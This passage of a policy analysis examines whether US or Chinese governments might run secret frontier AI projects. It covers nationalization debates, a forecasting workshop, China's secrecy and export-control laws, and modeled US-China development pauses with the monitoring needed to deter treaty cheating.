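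American policy has mostly stayed early in this sequence. President Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on powerful models and large computing clusters. The Trump administration has arranged early access to new models and temporarily cut off two of Anthropic's. These steps gave officials more influence over finished models than over what companies train. Government control would bring much more secrecy if officials moved development itself into classified facilities.

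The Cairo Review lists four events that could push Washington further:

- a model with widely recognized dangerous abilities, such as finding software flaws on its own
- a major training run or jump in ability that officials discover too late
- heavy military dependence on frontier models
- a geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough

An AI treaty could make some of these events less likely, because its inspectors would look for large training runs and its limits would slow the development of more dangerous models. But evidence that China was cheating would itself be a geopolitical shock, and it could come when American companies had stopped training and had no newer model to offer the government.

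### The calls for public ownership in 2026

Some people who discussed nationalization in 2026 were warning against it. Futurism reports that Alex Karp, chief executive of the military software company Palantir, predicted at a technology summit early in the year that if AI companies took white-collar jobs while refusing to help the military, the government would nationalize their technology. Karp had a commercial reason to favor cooperation with the Pentagon, but the dispute with Anthropic gave his warning some support.

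OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said around the same time that he had long thought it might be better if a government project built AGI. He added that this did not seem very likely on the current path, and called for a close partnership between governments and companies. His colleague Katherine Mulligan said that OpenAI's contracts would not require it to give the Pentagon access to an AGI, because the company controlled which models it deployed.

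By June, politicians were discussing who should profit from AI. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax of 50 percent on certain AI companies, payable in shares, according to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026). A public fund would hold the shares, vote on company decisions, take board seats and pay dividends to citizens. Trump was also open to public stakes, saying "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Officials reportedly held early talks with companies about giving up shares voluntarily, and OpenAI reportedly discussed a 5 percent stake.

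A small non-voting stake would give the government a share of the profits but little say over training. Sanders's fund would have much more influence. It might also make a secret project harder to run, because the fund's directors would be entitled to ask how the company was using its chips.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman went further in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he wrote that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take over their companies. His legal plan looks weak because the act lost its power to requisition property in 1953 and the Constitution requires compensation.

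Ackerman wants public control of AI and objects that the industry is embedding itself in the security state, so a classified government program would be close to the opposite of what he wants. But a law transferring the companies to the government would not by itself give the public any right to see their work. The government owns the Los Alamos laboratory, for example, and keeps its weapons research secret.

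In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes both government control and government ownership of AI. He argues that every major technological revolution produces calls for central management in the name of safety, security or jobs. His point is a reason to distrust such calls, but it does not show whether the danger is real this time. Congress did decide in 1946 that atomic energy was too dangerous for private ownership.

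### The 2025 forecasting workshop

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes an attempt to quantify these possibilities. Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy met online for three hours. The organizers had listed 82 candidates and invited 26. The experts' previous employers included the Pentagon, the CIA, an Energy Department laboratory and two major AI companies.

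The participants had to imagine that the first AI system to speed up AI research tenfold arrives in the United States by the end of 2035. AI research here means work on algorithms and new model designs, not hardware or the engineering of large training runs. In an ideal test, judges would compare what research teams achieved in one week using the system with what teams achieved in ten weeks without recent AI.

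The participants then estimated the probability that a government-led project would build the system. A project counted as government-led only if the government both decided when to start and stop development and acquired the finished model. Neither a presidential power to halt a company's training run nor a law that made companies hand over copies of militarily important models would be enough.

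Participants first made private estimates, then saw each other's reasons and data on past technologies. After a discussion, they gave their final estimates. The mean of their median estimates for the probability of a government-led project was 34 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 11 to 61 percent. They divided the 34 percent among five kinds of project.

| Kind of project | Probability | How it would work |
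|---|---|---|
| Consortium | 14% | The government coordinates two or more laboratories |
| Single contractor | 9% | One company agrees to do the work |
| Government laboratory | 4% | One government laboratory does the work from start to finish |
| Nationalization | 4% | The government takes over a company's project midway and finishes it in its own laboratory |
| Compulsion | 3% | The government forces one company to do the work |

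Consortia and voluntary contracts account for 23 of the 34 percentage points. Participants thought the government would rather draw on talent from several companies than choose one. They doubted it would compel companies, because the public and the industry would object and companies already wanted to build such systems. Five of the 11 thought compulsion would become more likely if a military adversary developed very advanced AI.

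Participants who expected a private project most often cited the government's preference for a supporting role and its slowness. Four participants thought the system might arrive within several years, before officials had organized anything.

The experts put the chance of a government-led project at 40 percent on average, and the forecasters put it at 28 percent. The experts may have been more confident that officials would act because they knew government better, or they may have overestimated the importance of the institutions they knew. With only five people in one group and six in the other, one or two unusual estimates could also explain much of the gap.

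Participants also estimated a 46 percent chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control a government-led project, if there was one. The experts again gave the higher figure, 53 percent against 40. Multiplying 34 percent by 46 percent gives a rough overall chance of 16 percent for a project under military or intelligence control.

### What past innovations suggest

The historical data covered 35 American innovations in five reference classes, which are groups of past cases that resemble the one in question.

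| Reference class | Share built by government-led projects |
|---|---|
| Megaprojects | 78% |
| Ambitious science and engineering projects | 63% |
| Technologies with both helpful and harmful uses | 57% |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% |
| Past AI developments | 23% |

Weighting all five classes equally gives an estimate of 59 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 21 to 88 percent. The estimate depends heavily on which comparison seems best. Someone who sees frontier AI as the next product of a private software industry will start near 23 percent, while someone who expects it to need funding on the scale of the moon program will start near 78 percent. None of the 35 innovations involved nationalization.

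Eight of the 11 participants raised their estimates because of these data, but most moved only a little. Their initial estimates explained about 90 percent of the variation in their final ones. At the time, Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave a lower figure of 13 percent for a similar question about a government project and "transformative AI".

### From government-led to secret

Eleven people cannot give a precise probability, and their wide intervals reflect that. They also made their estimates before the government's dispute with Anthropic, the shutdown of the company's two models and the talks about public stakes. Those events showed that officials were willing to pressure companies, which might have raised the estimates for compulsion. But the Pentagon found several companies willing to replace Anthropic, which makes compulsion less necessary.

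The 4 percent for nationalization covers only a takeover in the middle of the decisive project. If the government nationalized a company before that project began, the case would count as a government laboratory, and if it seized the company after training had finished, the project would not count as government-led. Three participants thought the government was more likely to acquire such a system once it existed.

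A government-led project could also be fairly open, as much of the Apollo program was. The workshop's questions did not cover secrecy. The figure for military or intelligence control is only a rough guide to secrecy, because civilian agencies can also classify their work and a company with a classified contract might not meet the workshop's definition.

None of the questions assumed a treaty, so the figures are a baseline. A treaty that stopped companies from training frontier models would make the tenfold system less likely to arrive by 2035. If it arrived anyway, the chance that a government had built it would probably be well above 34 percent, because private developers would have had less opportunity to do so. One participant imagined the government banning AGI research at private companies and then hiring their researchers for its own laboratory.

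If a treaty left AI companies with idle chips and researchers without projects, the government could hire the researchers and rent the data centers, which would be easier than nationalizing the companies. It would not need to compensate shareholders, and courts would have no seizure to review. Foreign governments might still notice the missing researchers or ask about the registered chips.

Nationalization would be a poor way to start a covert program. Anthropic's shares trade publicly, so a forced purchase would alert investors and foreign governments at once. Compelling a company could be quieter because officials can classify the order, but enough of the company's staff would have to cooperate.

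Nationalization could lead to secrecy even if a government did it openly and for a reason other than secrecy. A government might take over AI companies to enforce a treaty, since it would then control the chips it had promised to register. The same officials would decide which staff received clearances and which rooms inspectors could enter, and no private owner could object if they later began prohibited work.

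## China's secrecy law and military-civil fusion

To hide frontier AI work, the US government would need a company's cooperation or a way around its owners and the courts. Chinese officials face fewer obstacles because China's secrecy law covers private organizations, and companies there have little room to refuse the Communist Party. Yet private companies lead Chinese AI development, and many let anyone download their best models, while the leading American developers mostly keep theirs closed.

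### What counts as a state secret

China's legislature passed the *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* in 1988 and revised it in 2010 and 2024. The current text (National People's Congress, 2024) defines state secrets as matters with a vital bearing on national security and interests that officials have identified through legal procedures and that only a limited number of people may know for a given period. The listed subjects include defense, diplomacy, economic and social development, and science and technology. The national secrecy administration can add others, and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, sets the scope of military secrets. Ross notes in *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) that the latest revision kept this broad definition.

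| Level | Harm expected from a leak | Normal maximum term |
|---|---|---|
| Top secret | Extremely serious | 30 years |
| Secret | Serious | 20 years |
| Confidential | Some | 10 years |

The secrecy terms appear in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), which shows the full Chinese text alongside the 2010 law and a 2023 draft. Officials can extend a term before it expires.

Central and provincial government bodies can classify information at all three levels and can authorize other organizations to do the same. City governments can use only the lower two levels. If an organization produces information that it thinks only a higher body can classify, it must protect the information first and then ask that body to decide. An organization may therefore have to keep a discovery secret before any official has ruled on it, although nothing in China is classified automatically from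 the moment it is created, as nuclear weapons data is in the United States.

The 2024 revision also added "work secrets". These are matters that an organization produces or obtains while carrying out its functions, and that are not state secrets but would do some harm if leaked. CBL Translations' *China Law Library* notes that agencies could widen the category through later rules, which worries foreign businesses, but that work secrets get weaker protection than state secrets. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that the category mainly binds government staff. It could still matter for AI, because a local government might treat its file on a data center's electricity supply as a work secret, and foreign analysts could otherwise use such a file to estimate how many chips the site holds.

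### Duties of companies and their staff

The 2024 changes to China's secrecy law mainly affect government agencies and companies with access to state secrets, according to Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect*. They would therefore affect an AI company mainly once it takes on secret work.

A company that develops weapons or integrates classified computer systems must first pass a review and obtain a secrecy qualification. Any organization that hires it for secret work must sign a confidentiality agreement with it. Computers that hold state secrets must pass an inspection before use, and the company may not connect them to the internet without approved protection. If it breaks the rules, officials can suspend its secret work or revoke its qualification.

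The law requires employers to vet everyone in a secret post. These employees must have good "political quality" and sign a secrecy pledge. They also need permission to leave the country, which officials must refuse if they think the trip would endanger national security or cause major losses to national interests. After leaving the post, they enter a cooling-off period that limits new jobs and, since the 2024 revision, foreign travel. Further rules on each party's responsibilities took effect in September 2024, according to Xinhua's *China unveils rules for implementing law on guarding state secrets* (2024).

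Two other laws extend these duties to people who hold no secret post. The 2017 National Intelligence Law compels organizations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts", in the translation quoted by Remler (2026) in *Red Lines*. They must also keep secret any intelligence work they learn of, so a cloud company that lent chips to an intelligence agency could not tell its other customers. The Counter-Espionage Law covers passing state secrets to foreign spy organizations, and a 2023 revision extended it to other documents and data that concern national security and interests. An engineer who sent training records abroad could therefore break the law even if nobody had marked them secret.

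### A private discovery under Chinese law

Suppose a Chinese company finds a training method that needs only a tenth of the usual computation. If an American company had found it, US officials would have to gain control of the method before they could classify it. China's secrecy law has no such requirement, and it lists science and technology among the subjects it covers. If a central ministry designated the method a state secret, the company would have to restrict it to named people, who would need permission to travel.

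The law is less clear about a company that objects to having its work classified. It mostly describes organizations classifying what they have produced themselves, so a ministry might have to either authorize the company to classify its own work or bring the work under a state contract. If the ministry and the company disagreed about whether the method was a secret, the secrecy administration would decide.

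This legal gap probably matters little in practice. Remler writes that no Chinese company has "the legal basis or political space to refuse" a request from the party, although he accepts that practical friction slows the military's adoption of civilian technology. Anthropic, by contrast, could refuse the Pentagon's terms and challenge the government in court.

### Military-civil fusion in practice

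Military-civil fusion is China's policy of joining civilian and military research, industry and procurement. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces it to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping began reforms that encouraged military companies to make civilian goods. President Hu Jintao introduced the current policy in 2007. Under Xi Jinping, it aims to let the armed forces use civilian technology and to make defense suppliers compete. Officials now use the term less in public, although their goals appear unchanged.

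McFaul and his co-authors at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology collected 2,857 notices in which the Chinese military announced the winners of AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024. The individual organizations that won the most contracts were state-owned defense companies and research institutions with long military ties. The electronics group CETC won 90, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes won 92.

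The "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of public universities with close military ties, won 114 of the contracts. Shanghai Jiao Tong University, a civilian university, won 14 public military AI contracts over the two years, including one to help track fast-moving targets, according to OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*.

Many of these universities also run laboratories with government or industry partners. Harbin Engineering University, one of the Seven Sons, lists 59 research institutes on its website, including a key laboratory for AI and a joint Chinese-Russian laboratory for polar technology. Neither laboratory appears in the contract notices. They might do no military AI work, or do it through grants and secret contracts that the notices leave out.

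Private companies are the largest group of suppliers. Of the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts, 243 did not describe themselves as state-owned, but their contracts were small. The table gives the published values for all 338, and its last column converts the average contract into H100s at 2025 prices.

| Type of supplier | Total value | Average contract | H100s it would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
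| State-owned companies | $242.9 million | $747,340 | about 24 |
| Companies with no declared state ownership | $100.8 million | $170,048 | about 5 |
| Universities and research institutes | $43.4 million | $161,438 | about 5 |

The notices that gave a price total $535.5 million, enough to buy about 17,000 H100s. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions (8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed), a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 100 days would need about 12,000 of them. With 16-bit arithmetic, it would need about twice as many, more than the whole sum would buy. The military spent this money on everything from drones to translation software. The notices are good evidence that the Chinese military buys and adapts AI, but they contain no sign of a military frontier model.

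A classified AI program could easily be missing from the public contract notices that McFaul and colleagues studied. They had no access to classified documents, and a company that performs well on a public contract may then receive work by private invitation. More than a quarter of the notices gave no price, and some titles revealed little. Northwestern Polytechnical University, for example, won almost $700,000 for "the Design and Verification of a Certain Model Algorithm".

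Other sources have partly closed. In 2023, CNKI, China's main academic database, cut off many foreign subscribers from dissertations and conference papers. The financial data company Wind stopped giving some overseas customers certain information about Chinese companies. Researchers can still use company websites and public business registers, as McFaul and colleagues did, but research institutes within state-owned groups often publish little about themselves.

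### How a laboratory's frontier work could disappear from view

A Chinese laboratory's work could become opaque in four steps, not necessarily in this order. The table separates facts established by official texts or direct observation, claims reported by journalists, and conjecture.

| Step | Documented | Reported | Conjectured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret designation | The law allows it for science and technology | Officials discussed treating AI leaks as a national security offense | A leading private laboratory's training work is already a state secret |
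| Travel limits | Staff in secret posts need permission to go abroad | Similar limits at private AI companies | The limits protect a hidden project |
| End of open releases | Draft export controls on the largest models | Talks on limiting foreign access to top models | Companies are secretly keeping better models for the state |
| Dedicated computing site | A large military complex in Beijing | Signs of underground construction there | The complex hides an AI data center |

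In July 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese officials were considering making the leak or theft of proprietary AI technology a national security offense and limiting who could fund AI startups. *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026) notes that the plans were still under discussion and might never take effect. No public evidence indicates that the government has declared frontier training at a leading private company secret, although such a designation could be hard to see from outside.

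The evidence for travel limits is better but still comes from unnamed sources. In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad (Bloomberg Law, *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms*, 2026). The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes the limits as informal and says that companies asked researchers to hand over their passports. Reuters could not immediately verify Bloomberg's report (Ghosh, *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, 2026).

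Chinese investment regulations that took effect on July 1 restrict companies from sending technical staff across borders in some cases, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. The government could have an ordinary reason for these limits, since foreign competitors want to hire Chinese researchers and learn their methods. But the limits would also help keep a covert program hidden by giving its staff fewer chances to defect. Vladimir Pasechnik, who exposed the size of the Soviet biological weapons program, defected during a business trip to France.

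### The draft controls on exporting models

China's Commerce Ministry led talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in mid-2026 about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) suggests that the Chinese government wanted a power it saw Washington using, since American officials were already working with companies to control the release of dangerous models.

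On October 16, the ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a company would need a license to export a large model's weights, source code or other core technology if the model met any of three tests:

- it took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
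- it ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the planned export controls concern models trained on "important data". China's internet regulator defines this broadly as data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or the public.

The size test would matter more than the computation test at first. No Chinese model released by October 20 had used more than about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the 10²⁶ threshold, but four had passed 2 trillion parameters. Many Chinese developers use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model works on each token, so the formula for training compute, 6 × parameters × tokens, counts only the active parameters. A model with 2 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion at a time and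 trains on 30 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than a tenth of the Chinese threshold but nine times the limit in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted.

According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), some exports would be illegal altogether, including high-performance AI agents used in defense or core government systems, and models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as services.

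The draft would not end open releases. It exempts technology that is already public, and the government promised simpler procedures, such as automatic licenses, for open-source exports. Foreigners could also keep using controlled models through websites and apps. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an October 22 announcement by an account affiliated with state television that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the new registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. In early December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal, although companies already had to register exports.

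China may adopt a stricter system for releasing AI models. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect China to let companies release basic models freely, to review frontier models for security risks, and to keep the most sensitive models inside the country. The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models* attributes a similar scheme to a panel of legal scholars, so it does not establish what officials have decided. Under such a system, foreign researchers could no longer examine the weights of the most sensitive models, though a model's existence would be hard to keep secret if Chinese businesses were using it.

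### The Beijing military complex

In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, suggests that a high-security military complex in southwest Beijing might house a dedicated secret computing site. The complex covers about 1,500 acres. Citing a *Financial Times* report, Webster notes that it is ten times the size of the Pentagon and shows signs of underground construction.

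Webster argues that the complex would suit a secret AI project. Its military purpose would explain the guards, and it has room for a very large data center, which is more efficient for training than several distant ones. A nearby lake could cool the chips and partly hide their heat. But in a preliminary, non-specialist review, he found no public evidence of large AI computing facilities there. He adds that a government running a covert project would try to hide the evidence.

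To see how much this argument proves, an analyst can compare how likely the evidence would be with and without a secret AI project:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if there is a project) ÷ P(evidence if there is none)

A command center built to survive a war would also be huge, heavily guarded and partly underground, so these features are almost as likely without an AI project as with one. A site's suitability for a project is therefore poor evidence that the project exists. As an illustration, if an analyst starts with a 2 percent chance that the site hides an AI project, and generously assumes that a project would make the visible features twice as likely, the chance rises to about 4 percent. Webster's review did not find a data center. If such a review would miss a real one half the time, that result brings the chance back to about 2 percent.

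Webster is right that a government would hide the evidence, which makes the failure to find any less informative. But the lack of evidence still doesn't support his idea. If it did, every closed military site in China would be equally suspect. New high-voltage lines, large cooling systems or unusually warm lake water would be better reasons for suspicion, because a command center is less likely to need that much power and cooling.

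### Why so much Chinese work is public

China's most capable known models come from companies that want customers, and most of these companies publish their models' weights. Luong counted more than 100,000 models built on Alibaba's Qwen family (*Two Loops*, 2026). Qwen models had nearly a billion downloads by August, according to a *South China Morning Post* figure cited in Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026).

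The Chinese government has allowed companies to release open-weight models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out that officials could have blocked the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, and concludes that officials saw no unacceptable risk. At a major AI conference in 2026, leaders of Chinese laboratories reported no official pressure to close their models, and Xi again praised open source, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). The leaders might not admit such pressure to foreign visitors, but their later releases were consistent with what they said.

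A chip shortage gives China another reason to favor open models. Cheung and Wang write that Chinese AI founders say the country is about two years behind the United States because it lacks computing power. Open weights partly make up for this, since outside developers improve the models and domestic chipmakers can optimize for a common model.

The shortage would also hinder a secret project. People in the Chinese industry told the Asia Society that Huawei's AI chips were roughly two generations behind the leading international ones. Frontier training still relied largely on advanced Nvidia hardware that Chinese companies used through partners abroad, where foreign data center operators could notice a large run. The tighter American rules of November 2026 may cut off some of that access. If Chinese companies then train on domestic chips instead, foreigners will have fewer ways to observe it.

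Chinese local governments announce new AI data centers, often with the planned capacity, to attract companies and to show national leaders that they are following policy. These announcements can exaggerate a site's capacity, but they give analysts a list of places to check.

Open models are limited evidence of what a company has built. ChinaTalk notes that a company that publishes weights normally keeps its training data and training code private. Outsiders can study the released model but cannot tell whether the company has a better one. The Chinese government knows more, because developers must submit documents and pass a security assessment before offering an AI product to the public. Remler writes that officials can also obtain training data and model parameters.

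### Secrecy by default or openness for profit

Some analysts think the Chinese system is secretive by default and permits openness only temporarily. The law supports this view, since officials can withdraw permission quickly and no independent court is likely to stop them. Remler reads the open releases as a sign that the party is confident it can let AI spread because it controls the companies that make it. The travel limits and export proposals of 2026 suggest that officials are already narrowing this permission.

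Others see commercial incentives as the stronger force. Luong describes a cycle in which wide use of Chinese models leads to improvements, which attract more users. A government that ended this cycle would lose foreign customers and influence, and might slow its own companies. The registration of DeepSeek and MiniMax within a week of the new proposal supports this view, because officials could easily have delayed it.

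The commercial view better fits the evidence from 2026 for private companies, while the view that secrecy is normal better fits military work, since researchers see only the contracts that the armed forces choose to publish. A company can do both kinds of work, and researchers can learn little about its military work from a model it publishes.

China's tightening in 2026 happened without an AI treaty, mostly for reasons of rivalry, security and the protection of valuable technology. A treaty would also remove the commercial reason for openness for the models it restricts. Chinese companies publish models to win users, but publishing a prohibited model would prove that they had broken the rules. Today, a sudden end to Chinese releases would alert foreign governments that something had changed. If a treaty stopped frontier training, new frontier releases would end whether China was complying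 or cheating, so their absence would no longer be a warning.

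## A modeled US-China pause and the secret project inside it

Two models from 2026 offer estimates of how far a secret AI project would get while an agreement was in force, which past weapons programs and current laws cannot show. *AI 2040: Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, describes a US-China deal and estimates how quickly a hidden Chinese project could advance under it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long two rivals would keep honoring a pause.

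### The deal in Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, published Plan A in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the aim of Plan A as slowing superintelligence down so that the world is ready when it comes. According to an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who oversees the project, the authors see a 5 to 20 percent chance that something like Plan A will happen (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

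Under the deal, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, locate the existing ones and move nearly all of them into data centers that both countries could audit. Companies would keep training models there, below a capability ceiling that the two governments would raise together. Developers would publish their training methods but not their models' weights. In the scenario, the countries reach the deal in 2029 and pause in 2035, when AI surpasses the top human experts. They use these systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe, then resume development in 2040.

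Plan A would let the world's computing capacity keep growing, whereas the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit almost all large training runs. Plan A is designed so that progress comes mainly from more chips and much less from better methods, because a secret project can copy published methods but not chips.

### How many chips could stay hidden

The AI Futures Project estimated that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, begun a year before the deal, could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This 80 percent interval assumes that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently. This report takes the estimate from a reader who quoted the project's supplement in an online discussion. The same reader gave the median size of a secret project as 1.5 million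 H100-equivalents, and a member of the AI Futures Project replied that this figure did not account for detection.

In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, says the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most are in data centers too large to hide easily, and officials could trace the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

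Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips a determined buyer can divert. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China through 2025 in violation of American export controls, with a median of 660,000. The median is about 3 percent of the roughly 20 million that Epoch AI counts worldwide, or more than twice the top of the Plan A interval. But smugglers only had to get the chips past American export officials, while a secret project would also have to keep them running for years without foreign inspectors or intelligence services finding them.

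In one branch of the scenario, China hides about 500,000 H100-equivalents. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, that cluster could perform about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, or 4,000 times the limit in their draft. It would be a very large project by 2026 standards, though small compared with the 200 million chips in the scenario.

### Why the authors expect the project to fall behind

The deal takes full effect in 2030, about a year before an unrestricted race would have produced superintelligence. The hidden project would need more than a decade to complete that last year of research because, one author said, research speed depends heavily on computing capacity. In a race, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents would have gone to AI research, while the hidden project would have 500,000.

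A rough calculation supports this answer. Gan assumes that quadrupling computing capacity only doubles research speed, so a project with 1/200 of the capacity would work about 14 times more slowly (√200 ≈ 14). The table gives the same calculation for other project sizes.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of 200 million | Years needed for one year of the race's research |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 22 |
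| 500,000 | 0.25% | 14 |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 8 |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 6 |

The claim that a secret project would need more than a decade therefore depends on the project's size. With 1.5 million chips or more, it might finish before the planned restart in 2040. The calculation leaves out chip failures and methods the project could copy from public research, which would speed it up. One commenter thought that most AI chips fail after about five years of use, and a hidden project would have trouble replacing them.

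The paper gives two further reasons for confidence. Under Plan A, everyone could use AI at the permitted level, so a secret project would gain an advantage only by going beyond it. The paper also predicts that lie detectors and better ways of auditing AI systems will rule out a hidden project by 2040. It predicts with less confidence that other governments would very likely detect a project of this size even without such tools.

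### Objections to Plan A

Critics in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that publishing all AI research would also give it to secret projects. One wanted governments to restrict publication instead, with American and Chinese officials working in each other's laboratories. Another pointed out that if someone then found a very efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know it, and either could use it without telling the other.

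The authors reply that publication also slows research down, because a company has less reason to pay for a discovery that its competitors can copy immediately. One of them has since conceded that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulators. A commenter doubted that regulators could achieve this, imagining an Indian company that publishes a vague description of a useful technique, which competitors copy while understaffed agencies are still arguing about it. The commenter thought such regulation could slow research by at most a factor of two, and that chips and factories would be much easier to control.

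Some critics think that fear of AI would not stop governments from cheating. They argue that if both governments thought AI very dangerous, they would agree on a lower ceiling, but each would still gain power over the other by secretly exceeding it. Others replied that governments sometimes keep commitments even when they would benefit from breaking them.

Kokotajlo accepts that the permitted chips could also become dangerous if the deal collapsed. He told Rodriguez and Cox that by the time a new race began, the world might have 10 or even 100 times as much computing capacity as when the deal started, so the race would be faster than the one the deal had prevented. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the paper on AI-enabled coups, has called these extra chips "dry tinder". Under Plan A, the data centers built after the deal should be destroyed if it breaks down, and each side would be able to destroy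 the other's. This would have to work during a crisis, when a government preparing to race would have strong reason to protect its chips.

Some critics would rather dismantle the chip industry during the pause. They estimate that countries would then need 10 to 20 years to rebuild it and train advanced AI again, which would leave time to revive a failed agreement.

### Gan's model of a pause

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, used a mathematical model to study the problem of growing capacity. The model has a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader's methods. Learning from the leader provides 81 percent of the follower's progress at first, but the follower has less to learn as the gap narrows. If the leader stops, the follower therefore needs 12 months to catch up, not six.

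In a mutual pause, neither country's AI improves, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes computing capacity doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of a country's own research each year. The follower stays just as far behind, but the later it starts a secret program, the less time it needs to catch up. Catching up takes 12 months if the program starts when the pause does, 8.61 months if it starts a year later, and 5.74 months if it starts two years later. The leader has that long to discover the cheating and restart its own program.

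Gan then gives each country a value of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances while its rival pauses gets 3.2, and the rival gets 0.6. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whether or not the other pauses, even though both prefer a mutual pause to a race.

Monitoring can change this, because a country caught in time ends up in a race worth only 1.0. If *p* is the chance of catching it in time, cheating does not pay when

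1.0 × *p* + 3.2 × (1 − *p*) ≤ 2.5,

which requires *p* to be at least 32 percent. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the same chance, and faster monitoring costs more. Each country gains 1.5 from a mutual pause compared with a race, so neither will spend more than that on monitoring.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time, in months | Average time in which inspectors must find cheating, in months | Value of cooperating after monitoring costs (a race is worth 1.0) |
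|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15 | 0.70 |

After 18.9 months, when a cheater would need 6.89 months to catch up, cooperating is worth no more than racing. Inspections could still deter cheating from then on, but neither country would pay for them. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last until month 31.8. After that, the planned 36-month pause would end before a cheater could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would never agree to pause.

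The date also depends on other assumptions. If the leader needed two months to restart its program, cooperation would last only until month 10.9. If both countries also committed to the same safety research and let inspectors verify it, cooperation would last until month 25.5. If the follower had as much computing capacity as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months at the start, so the countries could not sustain a pause at the original monitoring cost.

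In the model, if the follower learned from the leader at half the rate, it would need 14.9 months to catch up at the start instead of 12. Restricting publication to keep methods secret might therefore gain the leader about three months, which would be useful but would not replace monitoring.

### What the dates depend on

Gan calls his calibration illustrative. He had no evidence to guide the values he assigned to survival and to control over AI. He took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgments, so his model is not an independent check on Plan A. His finding that catch-up time shrinks during a pause is more reliable than the specific dates, because it mainly requires that chips keep accumulating and that research uses them.

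Deterring a country from cheating is also different from catching it. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would still have a 68 percent chance of succeeding. A government that feared losing control of superintelligence might find that risk unacceptable and want much stricter monitoring, which would make the agreement harder to afford.

Gan counts cheating as successful once the follower's AI passes the leader's paused AI. In his calibration, a follower that cheated from the first day would succeed by this measure, but a leader that resumed only after the full 36 months would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower's temporary lead would matter only if the follower could use it quickly, for example in a cyberattack.

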